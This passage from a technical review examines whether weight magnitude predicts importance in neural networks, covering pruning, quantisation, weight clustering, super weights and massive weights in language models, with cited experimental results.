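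In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) compared magnitude pruning with two more complex methods in over 4,000 experiments on a translation model and the image classifier ResNet-50. Magnitude pruning did about as well or better. When they left the first layer unpruned and trained for 50% longer, a ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights removed reached 76.52% accuracy, compared with 76.69% for the unpruned network. Hoefler and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 300 papers and concluded that sparse networks generalise as well as dense ones.

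Gale and colleagues also deleted weights at random, on the same schedule. On the translation model, random deletion did worse than the other three methods, which supports claim A. But it still gave "surprisingly reasonable results", and they suggest that the model recovers from damage during training. The comparison also slightly overstates how much size matters, because their magnitude pruning let deleted weights return if training pushed them away from zero, but their random pruning didn't.

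### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin used weight size for a different purpose, to find sparse networks that train as well as the full one. They trained a network from random starting values, deleted its smallest weights, and reset each surviving weight to its starting value. They repeated this cycle many times, typically removing 20% of the remaining weights each round, and then trained the sparse network that was left. They called this network a winning ticket if it matched the full network's accuracy in no more training steps than the full network needed.

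On a small digit classifier, a ticket with 21.1% of the weights reached its best validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and one with 3.6% performed about as well as the full network. Accuracy began to fall when 2.9% of the weights were left in the tickets, but at 21.1% when the same connections were given new random starting values. The weights in a ticket also moved further during training than the other weights.

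So a weight's final size can help identify which connections and starting values are good for learning a task. This is weak evidence about where a trained network stores its knowledge, because the reset erases everything the network has learned. The result also didn't hold reliably. On deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin had to use a low learning rate or raise the rate gradually at the start. Gale and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on ResNet-50 or the translation model, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open problems.

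### Why retraining weakens the inference

After retraining, a network's accuracy depends on what the deleted weights did and on how well the remaining weights can compensate. Han and colleagues retrained AlexNet for 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training, and used the same photographs. If a deleted weight held something useful, the network had ample opportunity to relearn it using the remaining weights.

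A more recent experiment shows that repairing a model after pruning can hide much of the damage. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compares pruning with and without reconstruction, which adjusts the remaining weights so that the pruned model reproduces the original's internal outputs on a small amount of text. Deleting the smallest half of the weights in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, left it with a perplexity of 568.93. Reconstruction reduced this to 7.94. With SparseGPT, which uses data to choose which weights to delete, the model had a perplexity of 7.59 before reconstruction and 7.41 after.

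After reconstruction, the two ways of choosing which weights to remove look about equally good. In the 32-billion-parameter version the order even reverses, with 4.36 for magnitude pruning and 4.69 for SparseGPT. The deleted weights clearly mattered to the original network, but the remaining weights could be adjusted to compensate. Reconstruction has a great advantage, though, because it can use the original model's outputs as targets.

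### Norms of whole filters

Image networks apply many small grids of weights called filters. Engineers often prefer to delete whole filters because zeros scattered among the weights are hard to turn into faster computation. Gale and colleagues note that magnitude pruning extends easily to groups of weights, which can be ranked by their norm, a measure of their overall size.

Ye and colleagues disputed the assumption that filters with smaller norms matter less in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018). The rescaling problem from the previous section applies to filters too, so a small norm needn't mean a small contribution. In *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2019), He and colleagues argued that ranking by norm works well only if the norms in a layer differ widely and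 the smallest are close to zero. Trained layers often fail to meet one or both conditions. Their method instead removes filters that resemble the rest of the layer, whatever their norm. If two filters of norm 5 are almost identical, removing one may harm the network less than removing a unique filter of norm 1.

### Why ranking by size fails in language models

Retraining a model with billions of weights is expensive, so researchers usually prune language models in one step and test them as they are. This makes the evidence cleaner, and it is much less favourable to size. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, deleted half of the weights in Meta's LLaMA models by three methods. These are the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text:

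| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, needs only one more ingredient than magnitude pruning. It scores the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ as

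$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the norm of unit $j$'s activations over a sample of text. It then deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of the matrix and leaves the others unchanged.

The small matrix from the start of this reference shows the effect. With a single example as the sample, the activation norms are 0.1, 1 and 5, and the scores are:

| | from unit 1 | from unit 2 | from unit 3 |
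|---|---|---|---|
| to unit A | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| to unit B | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |

If we delete one weight per row, magnitude pruning and Wanda both remove the 0.2 that feeds unit A. For unit B, magnitude pruning removes the −0.2, which changes the unit's sum from −0.55 to 0.45. Wanda instead removes the 0.5, the largest weight in the matrix, and the sum changes only to −0.6.

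Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a return to Optimal Brain Damage, applied to each unit separately, with a loss based on the unit's output instead of the network's loss. The curvature of that loss is the squared activation norm, so $S_{ij}$ ranks weights in the same order as $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$. SparseGPT is similarly based on Optimal Brain Surgeon, and both adjust the remaining weights as they delete others.

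Accounting for activation size is especially important in language models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models above roughly six billion parameters develop a few activations about 100 times larger than the typical one. A weight of 0.01 that multiplies such an activation contributes as much as a weight of 1 that multiplies a typical one, but magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight early.

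They also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the cause. Weights in the same column multiply the same activation, so all three scores rank the weights within a column the same way. Ranking LLaMA-7B's weights by size within each column instead of across the layer lowered perplexity from 17.29 to 8.86. This removed nearly three quarters of the increase over the unpruned model's 5.68, while still using only size. Size therefore seems to fail mostly because activations are uneven, and it works tolerably for comparing weights that receive the same input.

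This also weakens the argument for using weight size because it takes little compute. Wanda needs no gradients, and although Sun and colleagues sampled 128 passages of ordinary web text, even a single passage gave a perplexity of 7.66. Anyone who can run the model probably has enough compute to measure its activations.

### Where magnitude pruning stands now

Recent comparisons on open models mostly show the same pattern. The perplexities below are for models with half of their weights removed and no reconstruction. The Llama 3.1 figures come from *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026).

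| Model | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 568.93 | 7.59 | *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18.27 | 6.68 | *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.22 | 4.84 | *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 444.81 | 4.20 | *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.91 | 4.94 | *The Sparsity Whisperer* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40.27 | 2.59 | *The Sparsity Whisperer* |

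The size of the failure is hard to predict. In the original LLaMA family, the largest model degraded least, but Qwen2.5-72B does far worse than the 32B version, and Llama 3.1 405B does worse than the 70B model. The breakdown can also be sudden. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that raising sparsity from 50% to 60% in LLaMA-2-7B increased perplexity from 16 to 1,920 with magnitude pruning, compared with 6.92 to 10.79 with Wanda and 7.00 to 10.20 with SparseGPT.

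Despite these numbers, size is a useful guide to which weights can be removed. All three scores include the weight's magnitude, and they mostly agree. *All-in-One* (2026) compared the masks for one middle layer of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 91 to 94% of the deletions were the same under magnitude pruning as under Wanda or SparseGPT. Wanda doesn't adjust the surviving weights, so its advantage over magnitude pruning must come from its choice of deletions. If other layers and models are similar, changing fewer than one in ten deletions can determine whether the model remains usable. Most small weights can be removed with little damage, but removing a minority of them does severe damage, and their size doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

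Better local scores don't fully solve the problem either. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) scores query weights using the key matrix and key weights using the query matrix, because the two matrices act through their product. Across 15 models at 50% sparsity, this reduced the error in that product by an average of 60% relative to Wanda. Qwen2.5-72B improved, but Llama-3.1-70B had substantially higher perplexity despite the smaller error.

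Another group of methods changes the weights before pruning them by rotating a transformer's internal vectors, which can be done without changing the network's function. Suppose a row contains the weights 0.6 and 0.8. A suitable rotation turns them into 1 and 0, and if the inputs are rotated too, the zero weight can be deleted without changing the output. No single rotation can do this for all the thousands of rows in a real matrix, but it can make some entries safer to remove.

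*DenoiseRotator* (2025) derives how a rotation $R$ changes each pruning score. For example, magnitude pruning ranks the entries of $WR$ instead of $W$. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) reports that SliceGPT, RotPruner and DenoiseRotator have had substantial success, but that some of the added rotations can't be merged into neighbouring weights and so require extra memory and computation. The success of these methods casts some doubt on the idea that knowledge is stored in particular large weights, because rotation changes which weights are large.

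### Size after fine-tuning

Ranking weights by size also works less well when the pruned model has to do a new task. In *Movement Pruning*, Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020) gradually pruned BERT, an early language model, while fine-tuning it. They found that the weights stayed close to their pretrained values. Nearly the same weights were therefore smallest before and after fine-tuning, and magnitude pruning removed almost the same ones whatever the task.

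Movement pruning, an alternative to magnitude pruning, scores each weight by the direction in which fine-tuning pushes it. The score is a running total of minus the gradient times the weight, which rises when the weight moves away from zero and falls when it moves toward zero. If one weight shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and another grows from 0.05 to 0.2, movement pruning ranks the second higher, while magnitude pruning ranks the first higher.

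With only 3% of the weights left, magnitude pruning scored 54.5 on a reading test where the unpruned model scored 88.1. Movement pruning scored 76.3, and a variant with a more flexible threshold scored 79.9. When more than 70% of the weights remained, however, magnitude pruning beat every other method, with little or no loss in performance.

So the size of a pretrained weight is a poor guide to which few weights a new task needs most. This is compatible with claim B, since the large weights could be serving the old abilities while others serve the new one. Sanh and colleagues can't confirm that explanation, because they measured performance only on the new task and not whether the old abilities were preserved.

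### What do the small weights hold?

Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, tested how many of a pretrained model's smallest weights they could remove before its accuracy after fine-tuning dropped more than 1% below that of the full model. They removed the weights in one step, then fine-tuned the remaining ones on a task. In BERT, several OPT language models and some image models, they could remove about 30 to 50% of the weights without a significant drop in accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed more.

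The share of weights that could be removed before performance dropped depended on the task and the model. On a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's performance held steady until about 60% of its weights were removed, but that of OPT-1.3B, which has roughly ten times as many weights, held only until about 40%.

Jaiswal and colleagues infer from the sharp drop in accuracy that pretraining knowledge is stored in the large weights. The drop alone can't establish this, because deleting enough weights in any order eventually lowers accuracy. An informative test would measure how much earlier accuracy falls when weights are deleted at random.

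They also found that their masks closely matched those from a lottery ticket search, with a cosine similarity above 96%. Two random masks that each keep 80% of the weights would score 80%, so the match is closer than chance. A close match is also expected if fine-tuning barely moves the weights, as Sanh and colleagues observed, because the ranking by size then hardly changes between rounds.

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue for a seemingly quite different conclusion, that small weights encode knowledge vital for difficult tasks. The name refers to DNA that biologists once thought useless. They pruned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and two sizes of the chatbot Vicuna, and varied task difficulty in six ways, including the number of training examples, the number of options in a multiple-choice question, and how far the model's performance fell below people's.

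On easier versions of a task, the models could lose about 10 to 15% of their weights without much harm. For example, Vicuna-7B could lose up to 14% with no drop in its MMLU score when the prompt contained five worked examples, but not when it contained none. Jaiswal and colleagues found that models could lose far more, 30 to 50%. Much of the difference may be due to their fine-tuning after pruning, which Vicuna didn't receive.

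Yin and colleagues measure harm as the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, which may explain part of the link between difficulty and harm. Suppose a model scores 70% on questions with two options and 50% on questions with four. If pruning reduces it to guessing, its scores fall to 50% and 25%. The relative loss is 29% on the easier questions and 50% on the harder ones, although pruning has destroyed the ability in both cases.

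They also report rank correlations of 0.975 to 1 for pruning, against 0.32 to 0.87 for quantisation. Each correlation covers one level of difficulty, so a high value means that more pruning reliably does more harm at that level, not that harder tasks suffer more.

In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa in four ways: normally, with the small weights frozen at their pretrained values, with the small weights deleted, and with the small weights deleted but free to grow back. Both versions that kept the pretrained values did better than both that deleted them, including the one whose weights could grow back. Freezing the smallest 90% of weights did not reduce performance on three easier tasks, and freezing up to 70% did not noticeably reduce it on three harder ones.

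The small weights were therefore useful at their existing values, and the new task hardly needed them to change. This is some evidence against claim B, which assigns the new learning to the small weights, although Yin and colleagues tested only performance on the new task, not what the model retained. The failure to recover is also consistent with the success of reconstruction. Reconstruction uses the original model's outputs as a target, whereas fine-tuning uses only examples from one task, which may contain little of what the model learned in pretraining.

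None of this contradicts claim A. Yin and colleagues used three pruning methods (magnitude, SparseGPT and Wanda) and didn't remove equal numbers of large or random weights for comparison. Their results show that small weights matter, but large ones could still matter much more.

Recall of facts appears to be especially vulnerable to pruning. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used SparseGPT to prune four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, and found the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value. The limit was 30% for trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory, and 40% for a second set of factual questions. It rose to 50 or 60% when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. The models could still learn simple classification rules from examples in the prompt at 60 to 70% sparsity.

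Pruning improved accuracy in some cases. When the prompt gave an invented answer that contradicted the real one, and the task was to follow the prompt, OPT-30B's accuracy rose by 9.7%. Weaker recall of the true answer may have made the prompt easier to follow, though Jin and colleagues don't test this.

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in unpruned models of different sizes. Moving from OPT-30B to OPT-13B reduced recall of facts by more than 5%, while OPT-6.7B could still answer almost as well as the largest model when the answer was in the prompt. Smaller models have fewer weights of every size, so the pattern isn't good evidence that facts are stored specifically in small weights. Jin and colleagues conjecture that storing more independent facts takes proportionally more parameters, while a fairly small set can handle learning from the prompt. If so, deleting small weights harms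 recall mainly because there are so many of them, and a pruned model can keep a respectable average score while losing much of its factual knowledge.

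## What does quantisation show, and are the few indispensable weights the largest?

Quantisation rounds weights, which shifts nearly all of them slightly. This makes it a closer analogue of fine-tuning than pruning, which removes weights altogether. If large weights were especially sensitive to small shifts, storing them exactly should help a quantised model far more than storing other weights exactly.

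### Rounding to a grid

Language models commonly store each weight in 16 bits. The simplest way to cut this to three is to lay an evenly spaced grid of eight values over a group of weights and round each weight to the nearest one. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, give the spacing of the grid as

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. The largest weight in the group sets the spacing for all the others.

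Take a group of four weights: 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.4. With three bits the spacing is 0.4/4 = 0.1, the grid runs from −0.4 to 0.3, and rounding changes nothing. If the last weight is −2 instead, the spacing grows to 0.5:

| Original weight | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After rounding | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The large weight is preserved, and all the rounding error falls on its neighbours. Storing the −2 separately in 16 bits would let the other three return to the finer grid. That is a good reason to treat a large weight specially even if it does nothing useful for the model, and it is unrelated to knowledge. Engineers also limit the error by dividing the weights into small groups, often of 64 or 128, each with its own grid spacing.

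Lin and colleagues found that the average rounding error is about a quarter of the spacing between grid points. Within a group, this error doesn't depend on the weight's size. The harm from a small shift of a given size depends on the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight, so the weights that most need exact storage should be those with high curvature, often those that multiply large activations. A weight's size should matter only through its effect on the grid.

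### Which weights need full precision?

Lin and colleagues tested this on Meta's OPT language models. They rounded the weights to three bits in groups of 128, but kept a small share of the columns of each weight matrix in 16 bits. They chose the columns by the size of the activation that each one multiplies, by the norm of the column's weights, or at random. These are the perplexities on Wikipedia text with 1% of columns kept:

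| Model | All in 16 bits | All in 3 bits | 1% kept, by activation | 1% kept, by weight norm | 1% kept, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

Choosing columns by activation repaired nearly all the damage, and in the two larger models keeping 0.1% of them was almost enough. Choosing by norm did about as well as choosing at random, but with 3% of columns kept, random choice was clearly better in two of the three models, OPT-1.3B (61.49 for random, 98.08 for norm) and OPT-13B (39.71 and 54.49). But the test ranks whole columns, so it could miss a single very large weight in an otherwise ordinary column.

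Mixing two number formats in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects each important column by multiplying it by a factor $s$ and dividing the matching activation by $s$. This leaves the output unchanged before rounding. If the grid spacing stays the same, the column's rounding error has $1/s$ as much effect on the output. Doubling the top 1% of columns in OPT-6.7B lowered its perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Multiplying them by four gave 12.36, because the larger weights widened the grid spacing more often, which increased the rounding error of neighbouring weights.

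AWQ applies the rescaling freedom described in the theory section. It identifies the important weights from activations, then scales them up. Size tracks importance slightly better afterwards, but only because of this scaling.

Two other methods from the same period, SqueezeLLM and SpQR, do store some individual weights at higher precision. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SqueezeLLM as keeping the top 0.05% of outlying values in 16 bits, in a separate sparse matrix, and lists SpQR among the methods that set aside "sensitive weight outliers". That phrase combines two different reasons for setting a weight aside. In the example above, removing the −2 from the group helps because the remaining weights can then use a finer grid. A weight of 0.1 that multiplies an activation of 50 needs exact storage because rounding it to zero shifts the output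 by 5. If a method sets aside weights that are both large and sensitive, its success doesn't show which property mattered.

A 2026 experiment repeats the comparison in AWQ on newer models and with a more practical measure. Datta and colleagues rounded most weights to four bits, kept 5% or 10% of the weight groups in 16 bits, and measured how often the model wrote working code on the first attempt. They chose the groups at random, by magnitude, by the Optimal Brain Surgeon score, or by their own score, Weight-Adjusted Gradients (WAG), which multiplies each weight by its gradient. These are the average success rates:

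| Model | Random | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Surgeon | WAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 29.22% | 29.67% | 34.76% | 35.21% |
| Gemma3-12B | 52.29% | 52.69% | 52.44% | 53.25% |

On the smaller model, magnitude beat random choice by less than half a point, well within the variation between runs, while the other two scores gained more than five points. On Gemma3-12B, the differences were too small to rank the methods. Magnitude still had no clear advantage over random choice three years after AWQ, with different models and a different task.

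### Sharing a few values among millions of weights

A language model may not need exact weight values. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, replaced all the weights in each matrix with 16 to 64 shared values. They used K-means clustering to group weights of similar value, then replaced each weight with its group's average. Without retraining, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's perplexity rose only from 8.64 to 9.08.

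K-means avoids the stretched grid because outlying weights form their own small groups. It also places most of its shared values near zero, where most of the weights are. In one matrix with 20.2 million weights, 19 of the 32 values covered 90% of the weights, which left 13 for the sparse extremes. Clustering therefore probably stores the largest weights least exactly, but the model still works.

Aizpurua and colleagues then kept every weight in its group and changed only the shared values, in a single matrix in layer 10. These are the resulting perplexities for two of their models:

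| Change to the 32 shared values | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | SmolLM2-135M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.08 | 27.52 |
| New random values in the same order | 9.17 | 28.35 |
| New random values in scrambled order | 9.76 | 43.92 |
| Original values swapped at random between groups | 20.67 | 3,151 |
| Square root of each value's magnitude, sign kept | 1,160 | 31.5 |
| Same square roots, rescaled to the original mean and variance | 9.09 | 27.8 |

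They conclude that the relative rank of the values matters more than their exact magnitudes, as long as the variance of the weights stays about the same. The square roots preserve the order, but they increase the variance of the Llama matrix 55-fold, and the model collapses. Rescaling them repairs almost all the damage.

Another of their experiments helps to put these numbers in proportion. They shuffled the positions of all the weights in the same matrix, which destroys whatever the matrix had learned but leaves the collection of values unchanged. Perplexity rose to just 9.82 in Llama and 43.02 in SmolLM2. So Llama barely needs this particular matrix, and the small increase to 9.17 is less impressive than it first looks. But scrambling the order of the values did about as much harm as shuffling the whole matrix, while new values in the original order did only about an eighth as much in Llama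 and a twentieth in SmolLM2. Order does seem to carry most of what this matrix contributes. (Swapping the original values did even more harm than shuffling, probably because it gave extreme values to the crowded groups near zero. In Llama it raised the variance more than fivefold.)

"Rank" here means the order from the most negative value to the most positive. The experiments show that a strongly positive weight should stay strongly positive compared with the others, but not that weights at the extremes matter more than those near zero.

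The effect is also weaker in early layers. In layer 1 of Llama, new random values in the right order raised perplexity to 11.30, while scrambling the order raised it to 2,260. When Aizpurua and colleagues changed the values in one transformer block after another, starting from the last, changing two blocks destroyed all three models they tried. Correcting the mean and variance each time kept Llama within 1.6 times its normal perplexity until they had changed 56% of the network.

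They state several limits. The finding holds only when each weight stays in its assigned group, and they haven't derived why order should matter. Their main models have at most eight billion parameters and share one style of architecture. They didn't test coding or instruction-following, or whether the finding holds for a model whose weights haven't first been clustered.

### One weight against seven thousand

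Clustering suggests that models tolerate inexact weights very well. A few weights are different, because deleting just one of them can ruin a model. Yu and colleagues call these super weights, and they compared one directly with other large weights in LLaMA-7B:

| | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| One super weight deleted | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
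| 7,000 other largest weights deleted | 69.22% | 6.08 |

Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight. Deleting all 7,000 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while deleting the super weight lowered it by 35 points.

What makes this weight special is its position. Each transformer block contains a feed-forward part, whose last matrix (the down projection) writes the result into the shared residual stream. In LLaMA-7B, a very large activation reaches the down projection of an early layer, and the super weight multiplies it. The product is so large that it dominates the sum for that entry of the stream:

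$$Y_j \approx W_{jk}\,X_k$$

The resulting value, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation, passes through the rest of the network at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. Deleting the super weight shrinks this activation by 75%.

Super weights can be found by running a single prompt and looking for a down projection with a spike in both its input and its output. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. This method doesn't involve ranking weights by size. Most of the models examined had no more than three super weights, and the most in any model was six.

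A super weight influences the model's predictions in general rather than storing particular facts. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact LLaMA-7B predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, deletion shifted predictions towards common filler words and punctuation, making "the" about twice as likely, full stops five times as likely and commas ten times as likely. Restoring the super activation by hand, with the weight still deleted, raised average accuracy from 35.14% to 50.09%, which means that much of the weight's effect must come through other routes.

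Yu and colleagues also used super weights in quantisation, in a way that separates two reasons for setting a weight aside: to preserve its exact value and to allow a finer grid for the other weights. They clipped all the unusually large weights to a maximum value, which gives a finer grid, then rounded everything to four bits and restored only the super weight. As more weights shared each grid, this method lost less accuracy than ordinary rounding. So for nearly all the large weights, keeping the exact value helped accuracy less than giving their neighbours a finer grid.

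Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletions in 2026. Besides the OLMo-1B result described earlier, they zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for four other models. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B and from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then took five models that weren't on the list and zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections of each:

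| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 24.08 | 24.04 |

Nothing happened, even though the Qwen model's largest weights are bigger than OLMo-1B's. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that high magnitude isn't enough to identify a super weight. That seems right, but the two lists contain different models, so these five may have super weights elsewhere or none at all. The comparison within LLaMA-7B is stronger evidence.

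Some models probably have no super weights. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for them in four mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. All four had activation spikes that pointed to candidates, but only Qwen3-MoE lost the ability to write coherent text when Wesel set the candidate weights to zero. Some of the spikes also disappeared when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts, so a single prompt can produce false candidates. Qwen3-MoE's three super weights are in the same experts that an earlier study, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, had identified as pivotal. Wesel suggests that the usual training pressure to spread work evenly among experts keeps any one weight from becoming critical, but doesn't test this. The evidence comes from a company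 blog and covers only four models.

An older result gives more support to size as a guide to importance. *BERT Busters* (2021) examined outlying parameters in the normalisation layers of BERT and its relatives. Zeroing 24 of them, a scaling factor and a bias in each of RoBERTa's 12 layers, almost quadrupled the model's loss. Zeroing 24 randomly chosen ordinary parameters had almost no effect. However, each scaling factor controls a whole entry of the vector passing through the network, so it affects far more than a single weight in a matrix does.

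### Massive weights, and how a model can learn to do without them

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, studied the step before the down projection, where two other matrices (the gate and up projections) compute the feed-forward part's intermediate activations, including the very large one that the super weight multiplies. They fed each model the marker that opens a text, found the largest intermediate activations in one early layer, and called the rows of the two matrices that produce them massive weights. These rows are identified only by the activations they produce, so they needn't contain any large individual weights.

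They tried two opposite deletions on that layer's gate and up projections. One zeroed the top five rows in each matrix, which in Llama-3-8B make up about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. The other kept those rows and zeroed the remaining ones.

| Model | Original perplexity | Top five rows deleted | Only the top five rows kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 104.57 | 10.15 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.68 | 11,135.81 | 3.47 |
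| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.41 | 1,785.56 | 2.47 |

Deleting a few rows did far more harm than deleting thousands. Oh and colleagues infer that pretraining concentrates its learning on massive weights. The result is equally consistent with a narrower reading, that these models can work mostly without one early layer's ordinary computation, provided they keep the huge activation it produces. That activation is associated with attention sinks, tokens that receive a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning, so it seems to regulate the network more than store knowledge.

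The dependence also varies with architecture. In Gemma-2 models, Oh and colleagues deleted both matrices in the layer with no noticeable loss. These models have extra normalisation steps after their attention and feed-forward parts, and the researchers found no attention sinks in them.

They then asked whether fine-tuning could reduce the dependence. They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices, and DoRA, a variant that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. They added MacDrop, which randomly zeroes massive weights at each training step and restores them afterwards. The share zeroed starts at 80% and falls steadily to zero, so the finished model has all its original weights.

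Ordinary performance improved slightly. For Llama-3-8B with DoRA, average accuracy on five general tests went from 76.1% to 76.4%. The difference was much larger when Oh and colleagues deleted the top three rows of massive weights from the fine-tuned models:

| Model and method | Accuracy after deletion, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after deletion, with MacDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 40.4% | 47.7% |
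| Llama-3-8B, DoRA | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7B, DoRA | 56.4% | 73.3% |

With DoRA, 579 training steps were enough to make Llama-3-8B almost independent of weights whose removal would otherwise have wrecked it. A model can therefore almost stop needing a weight even though the weight's value hasn't changed. This is evidence against treating indispensability as a fixed property that can be inferred from a weight's size.

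MacDrop's results also count somewhat against the intuition behind claim B, that fine-tuning should leave a model's most important weights alone, because MacDrop deliberately disrupts those weights and general performance didn't suffer. However, in a separate test with constant dropout, zeroing 85% or more of the massive weights throughout training reduced accuracy, and applying dropout to the layer's other weights never helped.

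### Multiplying the weight by its gradient

Datta and colleagues search for critical weights with a score that does include size. For a weight $\theta_i$ and loss $\ell$, the Weight-Adjusted Gradient is

$$\text{WAG}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}$$

A weight scores near zero if either its value or its gradient is tiny. A weight of 2 with a gradient of −0.01 scores 0.02. A weight of 0.1 with a gradient of −0.5 scores 0.05, so it ranks higher despite being 20 times smaller.

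They zeroed the weights with the highest scores, and separately those with the lowest (most negative) scores, in LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, then tested the models on coding, mathematics and commonsense reasoning. In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought performance close to zero on most of the tests. Zeroing the same number chosen by weight alone or gradient alone did much less damage. When 8,000 weights chosen by the absolute value of WAG were zeroed, Qwen3-4B answered a word problem about a boy named Greg by repeating his name endlessly. It still solved the problem when the 8,000 were chosen by weight or by gradient.

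The formula predicts only part of this. To first order, zeroing a weight changes the loss by $\text{WAG}_i$. Removing the weights with the highest scores should therefore raise the loss, as it did. But removing those with the most negative scores should lower it, and that also made the models collapse. Datta and colleagues prove their results for small percentage changes, and setting a weight to zero is a 100% change. WAG seems to be good at finding weights that the model depends on heavily, but it doesn't reliably predict what deleting them will do.

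Most of the weights that WAG selected were in the last layers, whereas super weights are typically in early ones. There may be several ways to break a language model by removing very few weights. It's also possible that a handful of the 1,500 weights caused most of the damage, since a weight that is both large and sensitive would score highly.

### How far do the two groups overlap?

Super weights are large, but not the largest. Yu and colleagues class them as outliers, and found that SqueezeLLM's separate store of outlying values always included them. Size can therefore greatly narrow the search for a super weight. But in LLaMA-7B it still leaves thousands of candidates, almost all of them harmless to delete, and size can't identify the one that isn't. Looking at the activations identifies it in a single run. The definition of massive weights doesn't involve size.

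These findings are consistent with claim A, and the LLaMA-7B results support it as a statement about averages. Deleting the 7,000 other large weights raised perplexity by 0.41. When Sun and colleagues deleted the smallest half of the same model's weights, roughly three billion of them, perplexity rose by 11.6. Per deleted weight, the large ones did about 15,000 times as much harm. The comparison is crude, because deletions interact, but a gap that wide is unlikely to come from the method alone. Deleting any one large weight still does little harm, apart from a few exceptions whose importance comes from the activations around them.

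Fine-tuning may not damage those exceptions even when they aren't frozen. Yu and colleagues found that super weights in fine-tuned models such as Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct were at the same positions as in the pretrained versions.

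## What happens when the large weights are frozen and the small ones trained?

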